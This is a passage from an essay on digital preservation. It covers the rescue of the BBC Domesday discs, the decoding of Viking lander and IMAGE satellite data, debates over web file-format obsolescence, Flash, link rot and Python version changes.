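| Experience of use | One television-sized screen, with text and pictures called up separately | Map, text and pictures side by side |

CAMiLEON's researchers did not want Finney to clean up the faults in the pictures, because they regarded them as part of what people saw in 1986. Darlington and his co-authors compared this disagreement with the argument over whether to play Bach on the piano or only on the instruments he knew. Finney has the stronger practical argument, because someone with a clean picture can add the speckles later, but nobody can recover from the disc detail that it never held. But his tapes contained only pictures, so even a full set would not show how the system worked.

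Which version is better depends on the user. Pearce's version made it easier than the original did for someone researching 1980s Shrewsbury to find the text and see it next to the photographs, but a historian of computing would learn little from Pearce's version about the 1986 interface. In 2010 volunteers at a computer museum in Cambridge faced the same choice and recorded it in a diary, the Centre for Computing History's *BBC Domesday Preservation Project*. They expected most of their users to be studying British history, so they put the data first. They could do this because they had a working original for anyone who wanted the full experience.

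Reconstruction also depends on a working original more than the finished product suggests. Ariadne called such a machine "invaluable" for checking the new version, and considered the rescue just in time because wear between the players and the discs had made loading delicate. The Cambridge volunteers were less worried. They built one good system out of two broken ones and found it quite hardy, even during the roughly 24 hours it took to copy the data from one side of a disc.

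### Permission to show it

Even after both methods had worked, copyright still restricted public access to the discs. The Community Disc combines Ordnance Survey maps with writing and photographs by hundreds of thousands of people, and the National Disc adds material from newspapers and picture libraries. The BBC had negotiated good terms in the 1980s, but ATSF explains that these would not cover a new publication, and that asking thousands of former schoolchildren for permission would take a lot of work. The rights will not expire soon either. British copyright in a signed text lasts for 70 years after the author's death, so the work of a ten-year-old from 1986 who lives to 80 is protected until the end of 2126.

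BBC Worldwide, the copyright holder, approved the display at Kew. Pearce's version went onto the web in 2004. The BBC waited until May 2011 to put the Community Disc online, on a site called Domesday Reloaded, and left out the National Disc, for which copyright questions were still unresolved. Wheatley pointed out that an emulator might be legal only for people who owned the original discs. Copyright is a particular problem for emulation because it reproduces everything on a disc along with the software, while a reconstruction can leave out material its makers don't have permission to use.

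The Cambridge museum was bolder and decided to publish on a non-profit, educational basis. It invited anyone who objected to get in touch and promised to work with them to remove the material.

### Recording the signal, and what people can use now

More recently, volunteers have copied the discs by recording the raw electrical signal that a player picks up, before the player turns it into pictures and data. They use the Domesday Duplicator, a device developed by Domesday86, a project to recreate the system with new hardware. Separate software then decodes the recording. The current device measures the signal 40 million times a second. One side of a disc, recorded at a slightly lower rate, took up 103 gigabytes.

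This avoids a choice the earlier teams had to make. CAMiLEON captured pictures after a player had processed them, so its copy permanently includes any flaws the player introduced. If someone writes a better decoder in twenty years, they can run it on the same recording of the raw signal. The device also works with many ordinary laserdisc players, which are easier to find than a VP415. The volunteers have put disc images on the Internet Archive. Domesday86 wants people to use them from a real BBC Master, and says its replacement for the player's video functions is still in progress.

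Anyone with a web browser can now try the system using the emulator on the Centre for Computing History's page *The BBC Domesday System*. The emulator is another adaptation of BeebEm, and it runs both sides of the Community Disc and the interactive side of the National Disc. The museum also has several original systems that visitors can use.

Those machines have outlasted most of the attempts to replace them. CAMiLEON's prototype never became a public service. Pearce's website went offline in 2008, after his death. In 2011 Tim Gollins, head of digital preservation at the National Archives, told the student newspaper *Felix* (*Can we simply 'Ctrl+S' our past?*) that the BBC's new version would be safer because it used HTML, which was everywhere. He was right about HTML, but the live site closed in June 2018, leaving an archived copy with the National Archives.

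### Were the discs lost in fifteen years?

The discs became famous through a story in *The Observer* on 3 March 2002. McKie and Thorpe reported that nobody could read the discs, while the book of 1086 was in fine condition at Kew. But their article also contained evidence that the discs could be read. It mentioned a handful of surviving machines, and Wheatley told them he was confident of recovering all the images, maps and text. The institution that kept the 1086 book owned one of the working machines.

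*The Doomsday Machine* (O'Donnell, 2004) called the unreadable disc an "urban myth" and said the material had only been difficult to access. *On the brink of a digital doomsday?* (Tredinnick, 2015) went further and took the case as evidence of how robust digital data is. That is too generous, because the original data tapes are almost certainly gone and the discs survived partly by luck, thanks to a cupboard in Brighton, a producer who took tapes home, and a BBC department that could still play them. Many contributors never saw the result because few places had the equipment even when it was new.

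The rescuers could also ask the people who had built the system. Armstrong and Finney were still explaining their decisions in 2009, at the Computer Conservation Society's London seminar *The BBC Domesday Book Project and its Legacy*. Pearce would probably have needed much longer than sixteen months without Porter's program and his own memory of 1980s programming. *Domesday Redux* warns that a rescue of this kind is not a model for routine work.

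Comparisons with the Domesday Book of 1086 overstate how readable the older book is. Its text is handwritten, heavily abbreviated Latin, and ATSF wonders how many of the journalists who praised its readability had tried to read it. *CAMiLEON project cracks twentieth-century "Domesday book"* (2002), a press release from the University of Michigan School of Information, said that anyone who understood Old English could read it easily, although the book is in Latin. Most people need a translation, and translations exist because schools and universities kept teaching Latin, whereas no comparable institution trained people to maintain LV-ROM players.

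Parchment has the advantage of tolerating neglect. The 1086 book could have gone unopened for fifty years with little damage, and a Latinist could still have read it. After the same neglect, there would probably have been no working player for the BBC discs and few people alive who remembered how the data fitted together.

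## Spacecraft data without the key to decode it: Viking and IMAGE

The best-known story of data lasting longer than the people who understood it comes from NASA's Viking mission, which put two landers on Mars in 1976. The usual story, which is only partly supported by good evidence, is that NASA still had the tapes from the mission's search for life but could not read them because the programmers had died.

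The data came from the Labeled Release experiment. Each lander sealed half a cubic centimetre of soil in a small cell, added a nutrient solution containing radioactive carbon, and measured the radioactivity of any gas that came off. Microbes that consumed the nutrient would release radioactive gas. The soil did release it, but most scientists decided that something non-biological in the soil was responsible.

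### The tapes and the dead programmers

Joseph Miller, a neurobiologist at the University of Southern California, asked NASA for the data in 1999. He studied daily biological rhythms and had noticed a regular rise and fall in a published graph of the gas. According to his account in the university's press release, *Signature of life on Mars found in decades-old data* (2001), it took several calls and about four months before NASA found the data on magnetic tapes, "in a format so old that the programmers who knew it had died". Miller worked instead from printouts kept by the experiment's designers, Gilbert Levin and Patricia Straat. *NASA Data Point to Mars 'Bugs,' Scientist Says* (Krolicki, 2001), a Reuters report, used the same quotation and added that Miller had so far assembled about a third of the data.

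David Williams, who looks after planetary data at NASA's space science archive, recalls in Mars Daily's *NASA's Viking Data Lives on, Inspires 40 Years Later* (2016) that when Miller called in the early 2000s, the archive had the biology data only on microfilm. Williams refused to lend what he believed was the last copy, and his team began to digitize it.

NASA's Planetary Data System gives the fullest account in *Archive of Viking Lander 1 and 2 Labeled Release Biology Experiment Data*, which documents the digital version that scientists now use. Staff typed it in by hand, mainly from computer printouts in Straat's personal files, and used NASA's microfilm where the printouts had gaps. This fits the acknowledgements in *Periodic Analysis of the Viking Lander Labeled Release Experiment*, where Miller, Straat and Levin thank NASA for records used "to fill gaps in our data files".

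It is therefore well established that the numbers survived on paper and film and that they were retyped. The claim that the tapes were unreadable rests on Miller's word, since both articles from 2001 quote him. He was presumably repeating what someone at NASA had told him, and he may have been right. NASA did have other Viking tapes, and it copied some of them to CD-ROM when most were at least 15 to 20 years old. But neither Williams nor the Planetary Data System mentions any biology tapes, and neither of the 2001 articles names the programmers or describes an attempt to decode the tapes. Williams's version also needs correcting, because the microfilm was not the only copy.

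Retyping introduced new errors. Two people entered the printouts separately and corrected any differences, but the microfilm was typed only once and then checked. Among about 2,000 readings that were in both sources, the Planetary Data System found five errors in the microfilm version (0.25%), including a wrong digit and a reversed pair of digits. The archive tags any reading more than four standard deviations from its neighbours, which should catch a wrong leading digit but would probably miss 5,421 typed for 5,412.

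### What the printouts did not explain

A reader of the printouts also needed to know how the instrument had been working. Each lander had two radiation detectors, but Viking 2 used only one for part of one test. Someone who did not know this could have mistaken the lower counts for a change in the soil. The archive multiplies those readings by 1.95 or 2.06, depending on when the lander took them, to make them comparable with the rest.

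The archivists also had to interpret the times, which Straat explained in 2000 were in seconds since midnight on the day of landing. To convert them into Earth dates, the archivists needed the length the Viking team had used for a Martian day. They compared Martian and Earth times in an old mission report and arrived at 88,775.241 seconds, within a few thousandths of a second of the accepted value. A reading stamped 887,752 therefore came almost exactly ten Martian days after that first midnight.

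A Martian day is about 24.66 hours long, and Miller and colleagues found the same period in the gas measurements. They suggested that the cycle might be the daily rhythm of a living organism. But the temperature in the test cell also rose and fell with that period, and they calculated that carbon dioxide dissolving in the damp soil and escaping again could account for 55% to 78% of the variation. In 2016, Mars Daily still described a non-biological explanation as the consensus.

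### Decoding the Viking seismometer

Viking 2 also carried the first seismometer to return data from Mars. Its digital files did survive, but according to *Viking*, a page by Japan's space agency (JAXA), they were effectively unavailable for over 35 years because they were hard to obtain and few people knew the format. Two groups, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Texas, had processed the readings independently, and JAXA decoded both versions.

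NASA's archive held the MIT version with a description of its format and the program that had produced it. JAXA's *Viking seismic data from NSSDC* explains how to read them:

1. Remove the wrapper that NASA's archive had put around each file.
2. Translate the program's text from EBCDIC, an old IBM character code, into ASCII. The letter A is 193 in EBCDIC and 65 in ASCII, so software that assumes the wrong code displays nonsense.
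3. Read the program, which is in PL/I, a programming language from the 1960s.
4. Repair the data files. These were already in ASCII, but an earlier conversion had lost two characters, ¬ and |, that indicated the length of each line. JAXA used the regular pattern of the lines to work out where they belonged.
5. Rearrange the result into a more convenient layout.

The program was less useful than the description. It converts an earlier, non-public set of tapes, so Yamamoto (2015), who extracted the program, recommends it only as a hint to the format. This supports the OAIS advice not to treat software as a substitute for documentation. Even with the description, seven files did not convert correctly, six of them because they start partway through a block of data.

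The Texas version was harder. A technical report described the general layout, but JAXA could not get access to the official document on the arrangement of the bits. It had to infer part of the format from the data, which engineers call reverse engineering. JAXA's *Viking VUS Tape* gives this structure:

| Unit | Size | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Header | 1,000 bytes | The number 5, which identifies a Viking tape, then the original tape's label and other details |
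| Data record | 11,250 bytes | 25 frames |
| Frame | 450 bytes | 75 words |
| Word | 6 bytes | 36 useful bits, because the first two bits of each byte are always zero |

To extract the readings from a frame, a program drops the empty bits and sets aside the first 18 words, which hold details such as the date. It then swaps the two halves of each remaining word and joins the words into one stream of 2,052 bits. In a six-bit word, for example, the swap would turn 110001 into 001110. A program that skipped the swap would still produce numbers, but they would be wrong. The program must also look for the 15-bit marker 101001101110000, which shows that the instrument changed modes and that a new clock reading follows.

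Some of this is guesswork. The manual for the frame's header describes words of 32 bits, so JAXA assumes the first four of the 36 are unused. The clock reading should have 24 bits, but the first reading in each stream has only 23, and the program has to double it. JAXA lists this as an unsolved problem.

To test its work, JAXA compared the two versions and redrew a graph from a 1977 scientific paper. JAXA's *Mars seismic data obtained by Viking Lander 2 mission in 1970's* reports that the versions were essentially identical and that the graph could be reproduced. This is good evidence that the decoding was right, since different mistakes in two different formats would be unlikely to give the same readings. But the comparison could not reveal faults already in the data before the two groups processed it. In *Current status of data restoration of the seismometer onboard Viking Lander 2*, Yamamoto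 and Yamada (2016) applied the method to all the data and found errors serious enough to make scientific analysis difficult.

Yosio Nakamura, a seismologist who had worked on the experiment, had also kept a set of files at the University of Texas. They were awkward to use because they mixed records of different lengths, so Lorenz (2016), in *PDS Viking Seismometer Archive Structure*, set out a simpler arrangement for NASA. The resulting archive has more than 300,000 records, but nobody has recovered the instrument's sensitivity and filter settings, according to the *Viking Lander 2 Seismic Dataset Description* from NASA's Planetary Data System. The instrument was usually at its most sensitive setting, at which a reading of 50 means a ground movement of 100 nanometres for a vibration of three cycles a second. At a lower setting, the same reading would mean a larger movement.

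### IMAGE: a signal that nobody could decode at first

NASA launched the IMAGE satellite in March 2000 to study the region of space dominated by the Earth's magnetic field, and lost contact with it in December 2005. The agency hoped that an eclipse in 2007 would interrupt the satellite's solar power for long enough to restart it. When the satellite did not restart, NASA declared the mission over.

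On 20 January 2018, Scott Tilley, an amateur astronomer in British Columbia, picked up an unexpected signal. Air & Space magazine's *NASA's On-Again, Off-Again Satellite* reports that he had been looking for a missing US Air Force satellite. The signal's frequency shifted as its source crossed the sky, like the pitch of a passing siren, and the shift matched IMAGE's orbit. NASA's *A Detailed Timeline of The IMAGE Mission Recovery* describes the recovery that followed.

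Tilley emailed James Burch, who had led the mission's scientific work, and Burch told its former director, Richard Burley. NASA had closed the mission's control centre and several of the ground stations that had tracked IMAGE. Lisa Rhoads, who had scheduled contacts with the spacecraft, recovered the old files the antennas needed to communicate with it. By 26 January, five antennas across the United States were receiving the signal. Its strength rose and fell, which suggested that the object was spinning, as IMAGE should have been. The next day Cees Bassa, an astronomer in the Netherlands, found the same signal in his own recordings from October 2016, so the object had been transmitting for at least fifteen months before anyone noticed.

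Burley wanted firmer proof. IMAGE's telemetry, the data it sends to Earth, should contain its identification number, 166, but the computers and operating systems the mission had used to read it no longer existed. Other missions still used the same software, but on a different operating system and in a version about a dozen releases newer. Some of IMAGE's files were on 16-year-old tapes, and Burley had to borrow a tape reader from the SOHO mission, which launched a solar observatory in 1995.

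The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Lab in Maryland made the first attempt to extract data. Its antenna quickly found the signal, but engineers lacked some of the settings they needed to decode it. For a working satellite, they could have looked these up online, according to the lab's *Satellite Hunters* (2018). Satellites send telemetry in frames, blocks of bits that begin with a fixed marker. A receiver set to the wrong bit rate or bit encoding will not find the marker at regular intervals.

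On 29 January the engineers tried combinations of settings for more than seven hours without success. The next afternoon the lead engineer, Tony Garcia, kept adjusting them and fine-tuned the bit rate. At about 2:15 p.m., after roughly eight hours of work in all, the receiver locked onto the frames. An hour later Tom Bialas, at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, found the number 166 in the first file. Burley's team needed two more days to decode the measurements, which showed a fully charged battery at about the same temperature as in 2005.

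By 14 February 2018 the laboratory had contacted IMAGE another 22 times and collected more than 57 hours of data. NASA was still hoping to regain control when it lost contact with the satellite again on 25 February. Burley suspected a problem with the direction of the satellite's spin axis relative to one of its antennas. That spring, Air & Space magazine reported that if NASA could restore control, it would decide whether to fund a new mission.

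### Testing a guess about a lost format

Trial and error worked for Garcia because he could recognize the right settings. Markers in satellite telemetry are often 32 bits long, and random bits match a given 32-bit pattern only about once in 4.3 billion tries. A receiver that keeps finding the marker at regular intervals is almost certainly set correctly.

The identification number is a weaker test on its own, because a program reading random bits would still get 166 about once in 256 tries. Written as eight bits, 166 is 10100110, so a program that started reading one bit too late would get 76 or 77 instead. The team also checked the battery's charge and temperature, because it knew roughly what values to expect.

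Once engineers have decoded enough values that match their expectations, they can also believe a surprising one. IMAGE's data showed that the satellite was running on a part of its power system that the team had thought dead since 2004. If they had decoded this value first, they would have had good reason to suspect the decoding.

Checks of this kind are less likely to catch an error that leaves the overall pattern intact. If someone guesses the Viking seismometer's sensitivity wrongly, every tremor appears the wrong size, but its shape and timing still look right.

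The information used to check decoded data also has to survive. Adrian Pearce could compare his new program with a working Domesday system, but the Viking landers were still on Mars, so the archivists relied on published graphs, mission reports and the people who had done the work. Straat could still explain the time stamps 24 years after the landings, and Nakamura released some of the missing documents on the seismometer's format after 37 years, in November 2013.

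## File formats on the web: how often do they become unreadable?

Only one mission used the Viking seismometer's format, but millions of people have files in HTML, the language of web pages, or PDF and expect to open them. Archivists have argued since the 1990s about whether such widely used formats become obsolete at all. An archive that expects them to has to spend money identifying the format of every file it receives, documenting it and preparing to convert it, which leaves less for collecting.

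### Rothenberg's forecast and Rosenthal's reply

Rothenberg's joke about "five years" concerned storage media, though people often quote it as a forecast for file formats. In *Avoiding Technological Quicksand*, he called it an "ironic observation". He gave no lifetime for file formats, but he thought it naive to expect future software to keep reading any document encoding for very long.

His reason was that the kinds of document people made were still changing. Organisations had already redesigned their "hierarchical" databases to fit the relational model, which stores data in linked tables, and some were now restructuring those for a newer model. He considered this the "fatal flaw" of migration, since even a perfect converter would lose anything that a new kind of document had no place for.

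David Rosenthal, one of the designers of LOCKSS, argued in a talk for librarians that experience with Microsoft had misled Rothenberg (*How are we “Ensuring the Longevity of Digital Documents”?*, 2009). In the early 1990s a word-processor file belonged to one program, whose maker could change the format at will. Microsoft profited from doing so, because people who received a file that their old version couldn't open had to buy the new one. But archives have the reverse problem of opening old files in new software. Rosenthal's counterexample was the Unix file system, which after 30 years could still read every disk it had ever written.

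The web made incompatible changes harder still. Publishers want as many readers as possible, and nobody wants a browser that can't show existing pages. Many independent programs read HTML, and no one can make them all switch at once. Rosenthal's slogan was that there is "no flag day on the Internet", a flag day being a date on which everybody has to switch. He added that a format is safe once it has an open-source reader, whose source code anyone may copy and rebuild. In *Format obsolescence* (Rosenthal, 2010) he concluded that obsolescence is rare and happens to little-used formats. He also challenged his opponents to name a widely used format created after 1995 that had become obsolete. According to *Is obsolescence overrated?* (Jackson, 2010), nobody had done so by the end of 2010.

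Rosenthal and Vicky Reich, who founded LOCKSS with him, restated the argument in April 2025 in *Cliff Lynch's festschrift* (Reich and Rosenthal, 2025). They compare web formats to network protocols, the rules by which computers exchange data. Protocols are extremely hard to change, as the slow adoption of IPv6, an internet protocol introduced in 1995, has shown. They also recall that Microsoft took a small step towards dropping old formats in 2008 and abandoned it after universal disdain. They write of files in other formats that "unless information was on the Web, almost no-one cared about it". This claim is the weakest part of their case because it would exclude most of the world's research data.

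### The archivists' objections

Sheila Morrissey worked for Portico, an archive of academic journals that used the methods Rosenthal criticized. *Sheila Morrissey's comment* (Rosenthal, 2009) contains her reply and his answers. She argued that companies keep inventing formats, many of them proprietary, and that architects' design programs had no satisfactory open-source substitutes. She also doubted that open-source file readers stored in a repository would still work when someone needed them, since such projects cost money to maintain.

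Rosenthal answered that a new format does not make an old one unreadable, and that an archive could run an old design program in an emulator. He complained that Morrissey had not shown that anyone was losing documents to obsolescence. His main concern was cost. He estimated that the Internet Archive, which copies web pages with little further processing, spent about $0.25 per gigabyte a year, and that Portico spent over $10. The comparison is rough, because the Internet Archive could spread its fixed costs over about 80 times as much data.

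Chris Rusbridge of Britain's Digital Curation Centre agreed with Rosenthal about common formats. But in *Rosenthal at Sun-PASIG in Malta* (Rusbridge, 2009), he pointed out that a lot of research data is not online, and that researchers often analyse it with their own poorly documented programs. He also objected to the advice to "just keep the bits", because later users need to know how the data was produced. Recording this can be the hardest part of the work, since the people who produced it need the explanation least.

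Andrew Jackson, who worked on preservation at the British Library, raised a more practical objection in *Format Obsolescence and Sustainable Access* (Jackson, 2011). He accepted that a format is not truly obsolete if open-source software can read it, but pointed out that most of the library's users, unlike him, could not compile that software. Rosenthal replied that making a convenient copy for users is a matter of access, not preservation. The OAIS standard separates the two less sharply, because it also requires archives to keep their holdings understandable.

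Euan Cochrane, another preservation specialist, argued that being able to open a file is not enough. Commenting on *Cleaning up the “Formats through tIme” mess* (Rosenthal, 2012), he wrote that newer programs often change what the user sees, and that no tool can check for this automatically across a large collection. He thought an archive that doesn't know whether it has preserved something is no better off than one that hasn't. Rosenthal considered exact display an impossible standard for the web, where two browsers can show the same page differently. He preferred to save far more material to a rougher standard.

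Cochrane's conclusion is too strong, since a report with a misplaced heading is much more useful than no report. But he is right to warn about silent failures. If a new program recalculates a spreadsheet differently, a reader who sees only the new figures has no reason to doubt them.

### Counting formats on the British web

*Formats over Time* (Jackson, 2012) analysed over 2.5 billion files that web crawlers, programs that copy pages automatically, had collected from the UK web between 1996 and 2010. Two tools, DROID and Apache Tika, identified each file's format by searching its contents for a signature, a sequence of bytes typical of a format.

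Tika failed to identify the format of about 1% of the files, and DROID about 10%. DROID also missed 1.3 million files that Tika recognised as PDFs, apparently because it required the correct end marker, `%%EOF`. Many PDFs that open normally have a slightly damaged marker, such as `%%EO`. An archive that rejected every file DROID could not identify would lose readable documents.

Jackson measured the time between each format's first and last appearance. Forty-seven formats had lasted 15 years, about the full span of the collection. Since 1997, roughly six new formats had appeared each year and about two had disappeared. Old versions also persisted. The 1996 files used two versions of HTML, and by 2010 all six versions were in use. But some formats were fading, including XBM, an early image format.

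These results are strong evidence against a five-year lifetime for formats on the web, since a format isn't obsolete if people are still publishing files in it. But Jackson's tools only identified the files without displaying them, so the study doesn't show whether a page from 1996 still looked right in 2010. A format may also still be readable after it disappears from the web. The dates are imprecise too, because a crawler may find a page years after its publication, which makes an old format seem to have stayed in use longer. Rosenthal at first welcomed the study as support for his position, but later acknowledged that it measured which formats people used, not which ones had become obsolete.

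Rosenthal found better support in a smaller study by Matt Holden of INA, France's national audiovisual archive (*Formats through time*, 2012). Holden examined all 16,813 image, sound and video files that INA held from the web of 1996 and 1997. Only 34 were in a problematic format, a type of video called VivoActive, and a common open-source player could still play those. The study tests obsolescence directly, but it covers only media files and does not show whether they looked and sounded as they originally had, which was Cochrane's question.

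### Converting a file only when someone asks for it

Rosenthal's advice to keep the original files and wait is safe only if an archive can still do something when a format does die. In 2005 the LOCKSS team published a method for this, on-demand migration, in *Transparent Format Migration of Preserved Web Content* (Rosenthal, Lipkis and colleagues). It uses a feature that the web already had. When a browser requests a file, it sends a list of the formats it accepts, each with a preference between 0 and 1. The design works like this:

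1. The LOCKSS machine compares the browser's list with the format of the stored file. If the browser accepts that format, the machine sends the original.
2. If not, the machine searches its table of converters for one that turns the stored format into an acceptable one.
3. It converts the file and sends the result from the same web address, labelled with the new format. If it has no suitable converter, it sends an error message.

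Suppose the archive holds a picture as a GIF, an old image format, and a future browser gives PNG a preference of 1 and GIF a preference of 0. The archive converts the picture to PNG, and the reader never learns that the original was in a format the browser rejects.

The team tested this by pretending that GIF was obsolete. They had not yet built the full comparison in step 1, so they set the machine to treat GIF as unacceptable. The converted picture looked the same and arrived without noticeable delay. A future archive might also have to mark formats as unacceptable, because browsers usually end their lists of accepted formats with an entry that means "anything else, if necessary". Browsers therefore appear to accept formats they cannot display, and someone at the archive has to notice the problem.

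The National Archives of Australia chose to convert files on arrival, which reduces the number of formats it has to look after. On-demand migration leaves the choice of new format until later, when better converters may exist, and avoids converting files that nobody requests. Each file also goes through only one conversion, directly from the original. This approach also helped LOCKSS, because libraries that all keep the original can easily compare their copies. According to Reich and Rosenthal, the LOCKSS team built on-demand migration to answer critics and was sure that nobody would ever use it.

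### Adobe Flash

GIF was an easy test because good converters already existed. Flash was much harder. A Flash file could combine drawings, sound and animation with a program that responded to the user, and browsers played it with an add-on, Adobe's Flash Player. Jason Scott of the Internet Archive reports in *Flash Animations Live Forever at the Internet Archive* (Scott, 2020) that Flash files could again play smoothly in a browser, now without the add-on. He describes about 2000 to 2005 as the height of Flash, when nearly every browser had the player and artists released thousands of works.

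In July 2017 Adobe announced that it would withdraw Flash Player because newer web standards could do the same work. It stopped supporting the player after 31 December 2020 and blocked content from running in it from 12 January 2021 (Adobe, 2021). The block depended on the computer's clock. Data Horde's *A Preview of the Flash Kill Switch* explains that from midnight on that date, the player replaced each animation or game with a button that led to Adobe's announcement. Browser makers also removed their support for the player, and Adobe took down the download pages. Most people could no longer open Flash files, even though the files had not changed.

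Converting Flash files offered limited help. HTML5, the standard that could replace Flash, dates only from 2014, and Adobe's own software could not convert Flash to it until 2016. In *I Rest My Case* (2020), Rosenthal calls that conversion expensive and fragile. *fx(hash)* (2026), a paper on rescuing computer-generated art, notes that artists and museums nevertheless moved many works to HTML and JavaScript, the browser's own programming language.

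Most of the recovery has come from Ruffle, a free program that plays Flash files in a current browser. It emulates the Flash Player rather than a whole computer. The Internet Archive adopted it in November 2020, before the Flash shutdown, and soon had over 1,000 playable Flash items. Simple animations worked best because most of them used only a small set of commands.

Early in 2026, the Flash emulator Ruffle reported that it supported 99% of the older version of Flash's programming language, ActionScript, and 81% of its built-in functions. For ActionScript 3, introduced in 2006, the figures were 90% and 77%. These percentages count features, not works, so a game that needs one missing function may fail completely.

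Works that relied on a server are especially difficult to keep running. In a forum discussion under *Flashpoint Archive* (helloplanets, 2026), a developer complained that Ruffle did not support the function his games used to connect to their servers. He had kept all the server code, but only self-contained games would run.

The best evidence of what still fails comes from The NEXT, an online museum of digital art and literature. Its staff used to compare each work in Ruffle with the original on an old computer. If the result was not close enough, they tried Conifer, a web-archiving service that handled complex works better. In December 2025, Conifer's owner, the digital art organisation Rhizome, announced that it was retiring Conifer. *The Irony of Preservation* (2026) reports that when staff retested 282 works they had preserved with Conifer, only 85 could move to Ruffle. Many of the 282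 had been preserved with Conifer because Ruffle had not reproduced them well enough, so the failure rate for Flash as a whole is probably much lower.

By 8 May 2026 the museum had converted all 680 of its Flash works to Ruffle, but to finish in time it had stopped fully testing whether they behaved correctly. Staff checked only that Ruffle displayed something, spending about 15 minutes on each work. Some original pages contained a script that looked for Adobe's player, and staff had to disable that script before Ruffle would run. Cochrane's objection applies here, because a work that appears on the screen may still respond wrongly when clicked.

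### Does Flash support Rosenthal?

Rosenthal's view is that programmers will write an open-source reader for a format that enough people care about, and they did so for Flash with Ruffle. Flash also supports his advice to keep the original files, since Ruffle is useless without them. Volunteers at Flashpoint Archive, a community project that began in December 2017, have preserved over 170,000 games and animations made with Flash and other web technologies.

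Flash is a clear exception to the claim that only rare formats become obsolete. It was one of the most popular formats on the web, and many complex works had no adequate replacement player when Adobe blocked its own on January 12, 2021. That date was very close to a flag day, when everyone has to change software at once. Flash fits Rosenthal's explanation better than his generalisation. HTML is safe because many independent programs read it, whereas Flash depended on one company's player. Popularity therefore protects a format less than being readable by software from several makers.

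Rosenthal also admits that much Flash content has probably been lost. He blames archives that concentrated on formats they could migrate and so mostly failed to collect Flash. That is plausible, but he gives no figures. Copyright and the difficulty of copying interactive sites must also have discouraged archives.

A more recent case suggests that a format may become unreadable even when several independent browsers support it. XSLT is a language for turning data into a readable web page, and major browsers have supported it since the early 2000s. In *Removing XSLT for a more secure browser* (Freed and Röttsches, 2025), Google's Chrome team announced that XSLT would stop working for most Chrome users on 17 November 2026. The developers of Firefox and of WebKit, which Apple's Safari uses, also planned to remove it. The old code that runs XSLT has serious security flaws, and only about 0.02%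 of page loads use XSLT.

The planned removal of XSLT from browsers fits Rosenthal's prediction that rare formats are the ones in danger, but not his picture of a web that nobody can coordinate, because an agreement among three development teams covers nearly all browsers. The damage should be limited. *Intent to Deprecate and Remove* reports that roughly 72% of the approximately 220 sites surveyed by Chrome's developers still worked with XSLT turned off. The Chrome team also offers an extension that restores XSLT, which would let readers open archived pages without changes to the files.

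### Dead links and changed pages

Even if a browser can still decode and display a web page perfectly, the page loses part of its meaning when its links no longer lead to what its author cited. If a cited page is gone, which is called link rot, the reader sees an error. Content drift, where the cited page has changed, is harder to notice because the reader may mistake the new text for what the author read.

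Older links are more likely to be broken. *Research Artifacts in Software Engineering Publications* (2024) found that 29.8% of the programs and data sets linked from 2017 papers were unavailable, compared with 4.8% for 2022 papers. The rate was highest for those stored on temporary file-sharing services, at 32.6%. In a broader sample of scientific papers, *The Rise of Open Science* (2023) found problems with about 15% of links to data and methods from 2011 and under 5% of those from 2021.

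Pages in general disappear faster than these figures suggest. *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections* (2026) estimates that about 27% of the addresses on German university websites are replaced each year. If that rate stayed constant, about 39% of the original addresses would remain after three years (0.73 × 0.73 × 0.73).

Most counts of dead links rely on the status code that a server sends with each page, such as 404 for "not found" or 200 for "OK". The code is often wrong. Some servers send 200 with an error message, a home page or a test to keep out automated visitors. In *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer*, Zhang (2026) measured how often this happened in October 2026 with 4,795 web addresses from ExpertQA, a 2023 collection of claims and sources that experts had checked. By Zhang's automatic labels, 23.2% of the responses marked 200 lacked the page's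 main content.

Trusting the status code inflates the rate of silent drift, where a page seems to load but no longer supports the claim. The rate was 21.9% when the code was trusted and 5.8% when the content was checked, because a program that compares a claim with an error page counts the source as changed. Trusting the code also understates link rot, since it misses pages that have gone but still return 200. Even the corrected drift figure is incomplete, because about a quarter of the cited pages refused Zhang's automated request, and some of those would open in an ordinary browser.

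Older studies found much more drift. *Examining persistence of European open repository infrastructure* (2026) cites one from 2016 in which over 75% of the web pages that scholarly articles referred to had changed since the citation. That study counted any change to the page, whereas Zhang asked whether the page still supported a particular claim. A paragraph added at the bottom would count as a change in the 2016 study but usually wouldn't affect Zhang's result. Zhang's measure is more useful to a reader checking a claim, though the sources in that study were only about three years old.

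An author can guard against both problems by saving a copy of the cited page in a web archive and linking to that copy as well. The Memento protocol lets software request a page as it was on a given date, but only if someone archived a copy in time. A 2017 study, also cited in *Examining persistence of European open repository infrastructure*, found that 23% of the web references in theses and dissertations at a large university no longer worked.

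## Old research code: the same program text, a different result

Source code, the text a programmer writes, is a good test of whether keeping an encoding also keeps what it does. An archive can keep the text exactly, and anyone can then run the program and compare its answer with the original one. Here is a two-line program in Python, a language many scientists use:

```
answer = 3/2
print(answer)
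```

Python 2 prints 1, and Python 3 prints 1.5. Neither version gives an error message about the change in the first line, and the file's checksum stays the same. If the author had left out the brackets in the second line, which Python 2 allowed, Python 3 would have given a syntax error instead of running the program.

The program text does not show which answer is right. If the author was sharing three apples between two people, 1.5 is right and Python 2's answer of 1 was always wrong. If the author was counting how many pairs three shoes make, 1 is right and the program worked until Python 3 changed how it divides integers.

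Python's developers made this change deliberately. Zadka and van Rossum (2001) proposed it in *PEP 238* because the old rule gave 1 for 3/2 but 1.5 for 3.0/2, so a formula could go wrong whenever someone entered a whole number. They knew the change would break old programs, but argued that the amount of old code to fix was limited, while the old rule might affect an unlimited amount of future code. They considered letting each program declare which version of Python it needed, but rejected this because every new interpreter would have to imitate several older ones exactly. They thought it simpler for people to keep the old versions installed.

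To ease the transition, Python's developers added a separate symbol, `//`, for division that rounds down, and optional warnings about the old kind of division. Becker (2013), in *python3 integer division debugging*, a message to a Python mailing list, still called the change "the most insidious source of silent errors" in moving programs to Python 3. He wanted a tool to detect it and had looked for one in Python 3, but the tool was in Python 2.

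### Chemistry scripts that relied on the order of files

Results can also change when the language stays the same. In 2019 Yuheng Luo, a graduate student at the University of Hawaii, got different values from his colleagues when checking calculations on compounds from cyanobacteria. Bender (2019), in *A Code Glitch May Have Caused Errors*, traces the difference to Python scripts that Patrick Willoughby, Matthew Jansma and Thomas Hoye had published in 2014. The scripts calculate chemical shifts, which chemists compare with laboratory measurements to work out a molecule's structure.

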